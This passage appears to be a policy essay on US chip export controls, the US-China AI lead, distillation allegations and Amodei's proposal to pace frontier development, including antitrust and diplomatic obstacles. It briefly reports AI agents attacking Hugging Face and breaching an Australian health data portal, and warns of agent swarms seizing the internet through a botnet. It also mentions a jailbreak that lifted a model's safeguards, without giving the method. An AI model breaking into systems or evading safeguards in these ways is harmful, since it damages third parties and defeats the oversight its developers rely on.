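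The rule continues to apply after a chip has left the United States. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre that bought its chips legally can need a new licence if it later takes on Chinese customers. A court may still decide that the bureau has exceeded its authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had previously advised that selling computing power fell outside its rules, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. The House passed that bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it has not become law.

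Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule came into force on 19 November, so its full effect on Chinese models will not show until 2027.

AI companies also impose their own restrictions. OpenAI has blocked requests from China to its developer service since July 2024. Anthropic's ban also covers Chinese-owned companies based elsewhere.

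### How a rule on China could affect an American timetable

A longer lead over China would let an American developer slow down, but only if China is the rival that limits how long it can delay and the developer chooses to spend the extra time on safety. It is hard to say how much the restrictions have widened the lead, because nobody can observe how large it would have been without them.

Chip controls could also speed American developers up. Nvidia can sell a chip to an American cloud company if it can't sell it to Alibaba, and the government's January rule protected production for American customers. When Washington restricted remote access to chips in November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the rule would not reduce total revenue because so many buyers were already waiting for newer chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips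 to China* (2026). If she is right, other customers will buy the chips that would have been rented to Chinese companies. American developers and their cloud suppliers are among the biggest of those customers.

The remote-access rule may help American companies abroad too. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients headquartered in the United States if the supplier reports the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia while local competitors wait for licences. By contrast, neither Chinese nor American developers can use the H200s in Hong Kong.

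Lost sales could eventually slow American developers, because a chipmaker with less revenue has less to spend on designing the next chip. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, had said the Chinese market could reach about $50 billion a year. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the remote-access rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, which is hard to reconcile with Kress's claim. So far Nvidia has coped well without China, reporting 73% annual growth early in 2026 with no H200 revenue from the country. RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026) notes that China once provided at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue and that the April 2025 restrictions cost the company $5.5 billion.

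Security requirements slow developers more directly. If a model itself falls under export controls, its developer may have to check users' nationalities, find out who owns its business customers and keep some employees away from the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), written after the government's June order to Anthropic, advised AI companies to consider such checks.

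Chip controls could weaken or strengthen the argument that a safety law would let China win. A wider American lead makes that argument less convincing. But supporters of the controls also have to persuade Washington that China is a close and dangerous rival, and opponents of domestic regulation can use the same claim. The controls haven't ended the China argument. Andreessen Horowitz's campaign used it against California's SB 1047 almost two years after the controls took effect, and Trump used it to reject calls to slow down almost four years after they did.

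### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that, to comply, it had to disable both models for every customer.

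The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), Fable was a version of Mythos with extra guardrails for public use, and Amazon had reported a method that gave Fable's users abilities close to Mythos's. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other public models.

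The Commerce Department eased the restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the order four days later. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic promised in return to look for and deal with security risks in the models and to work with the government on standards for future ones. The administration had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners it approved, and OpenAI agreed but said this should not become the normal way to release a model.

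An export control interrupted one American release, and pressure from the administration narrowed another. But the order to Anthropic covered a British engineer in San Francisco as well as a customer in Shanghai, so it is weak evidence about the effect of rules aimed at China. Anthropic had also finished and released both models before the order arrived. The episode gives no sign that chip controls have changed what American developers train, how long they test it or how much they spend on safety.

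The broader trend doesn't settle the question either. Epoch AI dates a speed-up in progress at the frontier to about April 2024, when the chip controls had been in force for 18 months. The controls may have contributed by leaving American companies with more chips. But those companies were also spending far more on computing power, and OpenAI introduced reasoning models that September, which probably explains some of the later gains. Nobody can separate these causes without a similar period that had no controls to compare against. Still, the timing makes it harder to argue that the controls have already given American developers time to slow down.

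### Anthropic's case for chip controls

Anthropic has made the fullest argument that restricting China would make American AI development safer. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei (2025) disputed the view that DeepSeek's cheap and capable R1 had shown chip export controls to be pointless. He argued that AI companies constantly find ways to train a given model for less, but spend the savings on training a better one. An efficient Chinese developer would therefore make better use of extra chips, so its efficiency is a reason to keep chips from it.

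Amodei expected that AI better than almost everyone at almost everything would need millions of chips and arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought several American companies would have that many chips, but China would have them only if the controls failed. In a passage that 404 Media reprints, he called well-enforced controls the most important factor in whether the world becomes "unipolar or bipolar". He thought China might take the lead in a bipolar world by putting more of its talent and money into military uses, while the United States and its allies might make a temporary lead last in a unipolar world by using AI to build better AI. 404 Media's writer objected that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one are not the only choices.

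In Amodei's view, smuggling doesn't refute this argument, because the controls were never meant to stop a company from getting tens of thousands of chips. He thought it would be hard to hide the purchase of a million chips, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. Smugglers may have come closer to that scale than he expected. By May 2026, American prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

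Anthropic updated the case that month in *2028*, which describes two futures. In the first, Washington stops chip smuggling, remote access and distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the second, Washington doesn't stop them, and Chinese models stay a few months behind or catch up. The gap was four to eight months in most 2026 tests, so the first future implies that closing the loopholes would add between four and 20 months to the American lead.

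Anthropic bases its optimism mainly on chips. It cites estimates that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and that with tighter controls America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry. The paper doesn't explain how these estimates lead to a gap of 12 to 24 months, but a rough calculation gives a similar figure. In an example in Anthropic's safety policy, a normal year of progress multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by nine. If Chinese developers always had one eleventh of America's computing power and were otherwise equal, they would be about 13 months behind, which is how long effective computing power takes to grow elevenfold at that rate.

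That calculation is crude. The lag could be shorter, because American chips are divided among several developers, which also use many of them to serve customers rather than train models. It could also be longer, because a developer with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods sooner. A lag of 12 months seems plausible if the controls work as Anthropic hopes, but a lag of 24 months would also require some of this compounding research advantage.

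### Would Anthropic spend the lead on safety?

Amodei came closest to saying that restrictions on China could let American developers slow down when he appeared on ChinaTalk in early 2025. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, "maybe we can spend six months" making sure that its own systems were safe. He presented controls as a way for a country to stay ahead and have more time to be careful, whereas staying ahead by building faster leaves less time.

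In *2028*, Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models without adequate testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them. But it doesn't promise to delay a model, lengthen its tests or spend more on safety if America's lead grows. It mostly describes other benefits of a larger lead, including a stronger economy, better cyberdefence, more influence over global rules and more leverage when negotiating with Beijing about AI safety.

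In the paper's good future, the American lead is still growing in 2028, and American companies are still releasing models with large jumps in ability. The lead could grow even if these companies had used some of it for safety work, as long as China fell behind faster than they used it up. But a company that planned to use much of its lead this way would have reason to say when the lead should start shrinking. Anthropic also expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line. If so, the lead may never be large enough to use safely.

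The commitment to wait in Anthropic's safety policy wouldn't apply if OpenAI were close behind, even if Anthropic were two years ahead of China. American companies would probably have to agree among themselves to use such a lead to slow down.

Amodei's decision in November 2026 to delay training by at least six weeks is better evidence that he would use a lead for safety. Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of the six-to-twelve-month lead he says American developers have over China, not far from the quarter he suggested on ChinaTalk. The decision doesn't show that export controls made the delay possible, since Anthropic could have delayed for six weeks and stayed ahead of China even with a much smaller lead.

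### The objections

Nvidia argues that if American companies can't sell chips to China, Huawei will get the customers and money it needs to improve its own chips. When ChinaTalk asked Amodei about this, he thought the argument was probably correct over 10 to 15 years but almost irrelevant, because he expected the critical period for AI to come between 2026 and 2030. So the dispute depends partly on when powerful AI arrives. If it doesn't arrive until 2040, controls that helped China build a complete chip industry could leave the United States worse off.

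American officials seem to have accepted part of Nvidia's argument by late 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, they concluded that selling China the H200 while withholding newer chips could slow its push for independence. Beijing then blocked most of the chips and told companies to use Chinese ones, which counts against that theory and weakens the claim that lifting controls would restore China's dependence on Nvidia. A defender of the argument could still say that Beijing had learned from the original controls not to rely on American suppliers, and that a partial reversal came too late.

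Anthropic replies that China launched its major chip programmes years before the controls. It cites an unnamed executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that imported chips would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. The executive's view supports Anthropic's claim that the controls didn't cause that drive, but it also suggests that China will keep building its own chips whatever the US does.

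A related objection is that a shortage of chips makes Chinese developers more inventive. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be accelerating Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. In written testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Kyle Chan described Chinese companies compensating for a lack of chips with better algorithms and engineering, though he added that they also have much less capital than American companies.

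A chip shortage can make a company more efficient and still hold it back. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* reports that Wang Qi, then a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, called the shortage of chips and computing power "the most severe problem" and expected tighter controls to widen the gap in the short term. Amodei doubts that the controls caused DeepSeek's innovations, because the company already had a fairly large supply of chips. He also expects American developers to adopt those innovations and apply them to much larger clusters. If chip controls do lead Chinese engineers to invent new methods, American developers could therefore speed up by copying them.

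Some critics would prefer to speed up American AI development. American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy, calls attempts to slow China counterproductive and wants the US government to concentrate on innovation and on getting more countries to use American AI. This might keep America ahead, but Amodei warned that this option would leave less time to be careful.

Other critics think Anthropic supports export controls because they hurt its cheaper Chinese competitors. Anthropic's objection in June 2026, when the government used an export control on Claude, gives this view some support, because the company had spent over a year asking for stricter controls on other companies' chips. The two positions can still be consistent, because the order included no specific details of the security concern and blocked ordinary customers everywhere.

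### The distillation allegations

Chip controls don't stop a Chinese developer from distilling an American model by collecting its answers over the internet. American companies forbid this in their terms of service.

Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as The Decoder reports. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. OpenAI had told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, and repeated the accusation in a memo to Congress in February 2026.

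The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the Chinese companies gained. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the 16 million would total about 32 billion, roughly 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used in the first stage of training V3. But good examples matter much more in the later stages. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on only about 800,000 examples, and when it trained smaller open-weight models on the same set, they became much better at mathematics and programming. Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly collected several times that many from Claude, enough to improve their models substantially if the answers were useful, while DeepSeek allegedly collected far fewer.

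Anthropic's estimate that closing the loopholes could produce a 12-to-24-month lead combines distillation with smuggled and rented chips. The projection in Tom's Hardware that the Chinese lag could reach nine months combines distillation with rented chips, so neither figure shows how many months distillation alone accounts for. Anthropic thinks distillation and chip access are connected, because a developer needs a minimum number of chips to make good use of another model's answers.

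Distillation may not explain most of China's progress. DeepSeek trained an experimental version of R1, called R1-Zero, by having it solve problems through trial and error, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. Amodei said in early 2025 that he couldn't tell whether the reports about DeepSeek and OpenAI were accurate. He noted that a distilled model often has the same mannerisms as the original and hoped someone would turn this into a statistical test. Such a test could still mislead, because the web contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT, and a model trained on that text can pick up ChatGPT's habits even if its developer never used a fake account.

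Outsiders also can't inspect the account records behind Anthropic's numbers, and Anthropic would benefit commercially if the US government punished distillation. However, some evidence comes from China. According to Anthropic, a state-owned Chinese outlet described distillation as a "back door" that the country's AI companies depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher called it a shortcut that saves them from building their own training data. Distillation probably helps some Chinese developers considerably, but the evidence is too weak to say they would be a year behind without it.

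By May 2026 the White House had published a memo on the problem, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill against it. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that large-scale distillation is illegal and to make it easier for American companies to share information about suspicious accounts. Amodei said that some companies also defend themselves by hiding the written reasoning their models produce before answering, which is especially useful to copiers. Honest customers can't see that reasoning either.

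### How the lead depends on the leader

If Chinese developers learn from American models, the size of the American lead depends partly on when American companies release those models. Suppose a Chinese developer could match a new American model either ten months after it is finished, by doing its own research, or five months after it is released, by training on its answers. If the American company releases the model immediately, its lead is five months. If it waits three months, its lead grows to eight. Waiting more than five months doesn't extend the lead beyond ten months, because the Chinese developer would then catch up sooner through its own research.

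These numbers are invented, but they show why each month of delay in a release need not take a month off the lead. A pause in training is similar, because copying can bring a developer close to the best available model fairly quickly but gives it little help in going further. If American companies stopped producing better models, Chinese developers would have to make the next advance themselves. Judging a pause by how fast they close a gap now could therefore overstate the danger.

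One company can't get much of this benefit by itself. If Anthropic held back a model while OpenAI released an equally good one, Chinese developers could learn from OpenAI's. The benefit also disappears if a foreign state steals the unreleased model, and it shrinks if Chinese developers rely mainly on published research or their own discoveries.

Holding back a model also conflicts with Anthropic's other goals. Anthropic earns money by selling access to Claude, and in *2028* it asks the government to promote American AI around the world. But someone trying to copy a model is much harder to detect among millions of users than among a few dozen selected organisations.

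## Can American developers slow down together and keep their lead?

Given current gaps, the leading American developers could together delay their next advances by roughly two to five months and stay ahead of China. That is more than any of them could spare alone, but less than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. By the end of November 2026, two of them had promised to admit outside evaluators, but they had announced no shared limit on their pace.

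### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) called for pacing, which means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Employees of AI companies had used a similar title, *Pacing the Frontier*, for an open letter in July.

Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar flaws could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger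 ones.

Amodei's first step is for each company to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step whatever its rivals did. Evaluators don't slow anyone down by themselves, but companies can't see into one another's data centres, so they have little reason to trust a rival's promise to slow down unless somebody can check it.

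In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes two forms these limits could take. Under a checkpoint, a model that could exploit software flaws by itself at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer trained it further or released it. Companies could instead limit what goes into developing a model, such as the computing power for training or the use of AI to improve AI. A checkpoint delays only developers whose safety work has fallen behind, while a limit on computing power slows every developer it constrains.

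The third step is an agreement between democratic and authoritarian governments, which would require inspections or some other way to verify compliance. Amodei expects some steps to be much harder than others and doesn't insist on taking them in order.

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argues that developers in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, those projects could pull ahead, and Amodei thinks the projects would then either lose control of their AI or use it to dominate democracies militarily. So once American companies agree not to overtake one another, their lead over Chinese developers limits how much they can slow down.

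### How many months they could spare

A rough calculation shows how much this limit allows. The figures are illustrative, because nobody can measure a lead to the nearest month.

A company that slows down alone can spare about seven weeks, the typical time a model has held the record on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The real figure may be lower, since a company that has already held the record for a month has used up some of that time. If all the American developers slow down together, they can instead use their lead over China, which was four to seven months in most of the tests from 2026. Anthropic hopes the lead would be 12 to 24 months if Washington closed the loopholes in its controls.

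The companies would be unwise to use up their whole lead by slowing down. Estimates of how far DeepSeek's V4 Pro lags range from two to eight months. If the companies relied on an estimate that was too high, they could lose their lead before noticing, and getting back to full speed would take time. The table assumes that they keep two months of their lead in reserve.

| Situation | Lead in months | Delay available | Time they could spend at half speed |
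|---|---|---|---|
| One company alone | 1.6 | None | None |
| All American developers, low estimate | 4 | 2 months | 4 months |
| All American developers, high estimate | 7 | 5 months | 10 months |
| Anthropic's hoped-for lead, low estimate | 12 | 10 months | 20 months |
| Anthropic's hoped-for lead, high estimate | 24 | 22 months | 44 months |

At half speed, a developer loses half a month of its lead every month, so it can keep going for twice as long as if it had stopped completely. If L is the lead, R the reserve and v the American speed as a fraction of normal, the slowdown can last

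(L − R) / (1 − v) months.

The total delay is the present lead minus the reserve developers keep (L − R). A gentler slowdown spreads this delay over a longer period without changing the total. The size of the reserve matters a lot. If developers kept four months instead of two, they would have no time to slow down at the low estimate of the present lead.

Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. The current lead is too small to provide that much time, so his plan works only if the lead widens or Chinese developers slow down too.

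Chinese developers might slow down without agreeing to, because they learn from American models. Suppose American developers lead by six months, want to keep two months of that lead, and slow to half speed. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, the slowdown could last eight months and delay American progress by four. If they dropped to three-quarters of their normal speed, the gap would close by only a quarter of a month each month, so the slowdown could last 16 months and delay American progress by eight.

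ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that an American slowdown would probably slow Chinese developers considerably, because they follow American work. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't do so. The second figure builds on an estimate by IFP, a research group, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. IFP calculates that this should give the Americans a 13-month lead, but that distillation lets Chinese developers close about half of the gap. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own developers without first reaching an agreement with China. However, there is little evidence on how much distillation helps, and much of it comes from DeepSeek's experiments with R1.

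IFP's numbers also suggest that American developers could give up half their computing power and lose only about three months of their lead. Sixteen is four doublings, so if a sixteenfold advantage is worth 13 months, each halving loses about three. Developers would lose those months only once, provided their remaining computing power kept growing at the usual rate. If they froze their computing power instead, they would lose more of the lead every month.

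Not every American developer has the lead discussed above. In July, Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third in the world, so some American developers may already be level with a Chinese one. They would risk falling behind China even in a slowdown that left Anthropic and OpenAI safely ahead, so they have less reason to join.

The calculation also leaves out unreleased models, which ChinaTalk estimates add about two months to the American lead. A Chinese spy who stole one of those models could erase the lead immediately.

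The amount of progress developers make in a month can also change. If AI speeds up AI research, as Amodei believes it has begun to, the next six months could bring more new capability than the last twelve. A Chinese developer that reached that stage during an American slowdown might then pull ahead, and a reserve of two months would be too small. This is a reason to slow down well before the most dangerous stage, but it is also hardest to convince people that a slowdown is necessary that early.

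### Who agreed, and to what

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI too, whereas Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

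Musk's version would not have prevented the incident that alarmed Amodei. According to Holland & Knight, about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran a research model that OpenAI was using only internally. A company that withholds a powerful model from customers can still use it to build the next one, so holding back releases wouldn't give safety researchers more time before stronger models exist, though it does make a model harder for criminals to misuse and for rivals to copy.

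ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own model without an agreement. One capable company can undo much of the benefit of a joint slowdown by refusing to join. If Meta were three months behind the leaders and kept going at full speed, the others could delay by at most three months before it caught up, even if their lead over China were a year.

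Meta did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind.) The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The use of an external auditor resembles Amodei's first step. None of these measures limits how fast a company may build, and no court can enforce the accord.

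There are a few signs of further action. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in mid-September that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Their talks must therefore have begun before Amodei published his essay. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If so, Anthropic has begun to carry out its promise, but its inspector is less independent than its comparison with banking suggests, because a bank supervisor doesn't work for the bank.

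Anthropic decided on its own in November to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and nobody has reported a matching delay at OpenAI or Google. All three companies released new flagship models in October or November, but they had probably trained those models before or soon after the essay appeared, so the launches don't show that the companies broke their word. A slowdown would first show in models released in 2027.

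### What antitrust law allows

American companies may break antitrust law if they agree to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, including agreements between competitors. Amodei wrote in a footnote that some kinds of coordination would need government mediation or antitrust waivers.

Courts treat some agreements between competitors, including price fixing and agreements to restrict output, as illegal "per se", which means the companies lose without a chance to show that the agreement did more good than harm. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm to it. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see an agreement to pace AI development as a restriction on output, in which case a safety justification would probably not make it legal.

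Safety has failed before as a legal defence for limiting competition. In the 1970s a national society of engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978, reasoning that only Congress could decide that competition made a particular industry less safe. AI developers would be making the same kind of argument, although they could say that a catastrophe is a far greater danger than a badly built bridge.

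An agreement's wording and structure therefore matter a great deal. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow capability development together with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The table uses this distinction to rate the main options. The ratings are rough because no court has ruled on any of these options.

| What the companies do | Antitrust risk | Reason |
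|---|---|---|
| Agree to slow capability gains or delay releases | High | A court may call this a restriction on output |
| Agree to cap computing power for training | High | The cap limits how good their products can become |
| Agree that dangerous models must pass certain tests | Uncertain | This resembles an ordinary safety standard, but it could delay products |
| Do safety research together | Low | Each company still competes on speed and price |
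| Exchange details of accidents and attacks | Low, if they leave out prices and launch plans | Regulators have accepted similar exchanges about cyber threats |
| Admit outside evaluators separately | Very low | Nobody has to agree on anything with a competitor |
| Ask Congress together for a law | Very low | Courts protect the right to petition the government |

Joint research already has some legal protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures, and it limits damages for ventures that have notified the government. Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial. The Act would help Anthropic and OpenAI if they jointly studied how models deceive users, but it would not cover an agreement to postpone a product, because that is not research.

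The first lawsuit came six days after the essay. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that makes Grok, in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, the plaintiffs accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and ask for triple damages and an order to stop.

Stan reports that the consumers' lawyers treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' endorsements as acceptance. They call the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and cite no leaked emails or secret meetings. They use Amodei's remark about needing a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. As evidence of intent, they cite Altman's statement two days after the essay that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or legislation. They don't claim that the companies' fears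 about safety are fake.

The companies have a plausible defence. The Sherman Act punishes agreements, so each company can still slow down for its own reasons, and publicly supporting a slowdown is very different from agreeing on how much to slow. Their continued releases may also help them show that they restricted nothing. The defence would weaken if they agreed on actual limits, as Amodei asks. Even a lawsuit that fails can make executives more reluctant to discuss such limits.

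Congress could remove the antitrust problem by passing a narrow exemption or by setting the limits itself. Amodei prefers regulation. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, he calls rules for all American frontier companies the most effective way to pace development, because they also cover companies that won't cooperate voluntarily. Companies following a law wouldn't need to agree on anything with their competitors, so regulation would also avoid the antitrust problem. An exemption would let willing companies talk, but it couldn't make a company like Meta slow down if it stayed outside.

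Some supporters of strict antitrust enforcement oppose any waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose another structure for safety talks. Their suspicion has some basis, since companies allowed to discuss release dates could easily discuss prices too. Having a government official in the room would reduce that risk, and Amodei lists this kind of mediation as one option in his footnote.

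### Trump's refusal and the "gift to China"

President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of the essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Altman replied that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize, according to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Alberto concluded that a slowdown probably wouldn't happen. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in the UnHerd article *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

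Amodei's plan answers the simplest version of this objection, because it allows American companies to give up only as much time as they can spare. The objection is stronger if the estimates of the lead are wrong, or if American companies couldn't speed up again quickly. A legal limit could be particularly hard to reverse, because Congress might take a year to repeal it after new tests showed that China had caught up. A law that expired automatically, or that loosened its limits when the measured gap fell below a set number of months, would reduce this danger. It would also make official estimates of the gap far more important, and give companies that wanted looser limits a reason to argue that China was close.

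Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, made a different argument in November. He called Chinese models dangerous, blamed them for AI-based attacks, and said the best defence was for American developers to stay at the frontier (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He is right that defenders benefit from having better models than attackers, but American defenders would still have them during a slowdown that kept the lead. Developers can also give banks or hospitals early access to a model that they withhold from everyone else. And his argument doesn't cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face, which came from an American model.

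By then Trump had softened slightly. After meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in November, he told a Fox News reporter that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Amodei's second step could conceivably fit within those limits if it consisted of safety tests, but a cap on computing power probably couldn't.

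### Whom a slowdown would protect

Critics on the left and right suspect Anthropic of protecting its own position. *The American Conservative* argues that heavy regulation would create an AI cartel by imposing costs only large companies could afford. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives cause a race to the bottom, but asks why the industry should police itself when Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares.

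Costs could keep some competitors out. If The American Conservative's figure is right, Accenture will cost Anthropic about $200 million a year. Few start-ups could afford that, though Anthropic was paying SpaceX as much every five days for computing power in May 2026. Lawmakers could apply the rules only to companies that train models above a certain size, much as SB 53 and the RAISE Act already target the largest developers.

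The effect of the slowdown itself is less clear, because it depends on which companies have to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI would keep their lead if every company slowed by the same proportion, but smaller companies could catch up if the rules bound only those at the frontier. Open-weight developers would gain most, because businesses have less reason to pay for Claude over a free model when Claude is improving slowly. ChinaTalk expects American developers to lose some revenue in a slowdown, though it doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies.

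The American Conservative also questions the evaluators' independence. It reports that METR, Amodei's example of an evaluator, receives money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and it publicly criticised Anthropic's February risk report. Even so, a government that relied on embedded evaluators would have good reason to choose and pay them itself.

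### Beijing's response

Amodei's essay repeated his call for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony ..." (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei was trying to slow China down and widen the American lead, even though he accepted that pacing AI development would eventually require China's cooperation.

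Xiang has identified a real tension in the plan between widening the American lead and negotiating with China. American companies can delay their own progress by a year and keep their lead only if they start more than a year ahead or Chinese developers slow down too. Amodei hopes to gain that much of a lead mainly through chip controls. But a Chinese official reading the plan would see a proposal to widen the American lead and then negotiate. If both sides then slowed equally, China would stay behind for as long as the agreement lasted.

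Bauschard thinks a very large lead could even cause a conflict. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. China would then resemble the hostile laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model, which gambles because it expects to lose a careful race.

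Bauschard also asks what China would be leading in. Amodei fears AI-driven drones, but an army needs factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers to build them, and China is strong in manufacturing. A few months' lead on benchmarks may therefore be a poor guide to the military balance. If so, American developers could safely slow down by more than Amodei's limit allows, since falling slightly behind for a while wouldn't be a disaster. This argument would fail if a small lead in AI research could grow very quickly.

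Anthropic's reply to the main objection is that a larger lead gives Washington more leverage in negotiations. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, lends this some indirect support in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He observes that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes talks about cooperation harder. A country that thought it could not win might be more willing to accept limits, but it might also become more desperate. Nothing that has happened so far shows which is more likely.

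Chip controls have at least not stopped the two governments from talking. Beijing agreed to a new dialogue on AI less than two weeks after its commerce ministry attacked the essay. In November, Xi met Trump three days after the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. But China has not yet been asked in those talks to give up anything valuable, as it would be in an agreement on pacing.

### The US–China dialogue

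The dialogue began with Xi's visit to Washington in late September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, talk again by November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The statements differ mainly in that the White House refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council to AI.

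Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. That has become a practical concern, since Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there. Triolo thinks each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to report to each other. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

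A channel like this could help after an accident, when one government might mistake a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. It would do little to verify a slowdown, because a developer can train a more powerful model without causing an incident. McGuire thought the modest results in September might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on.

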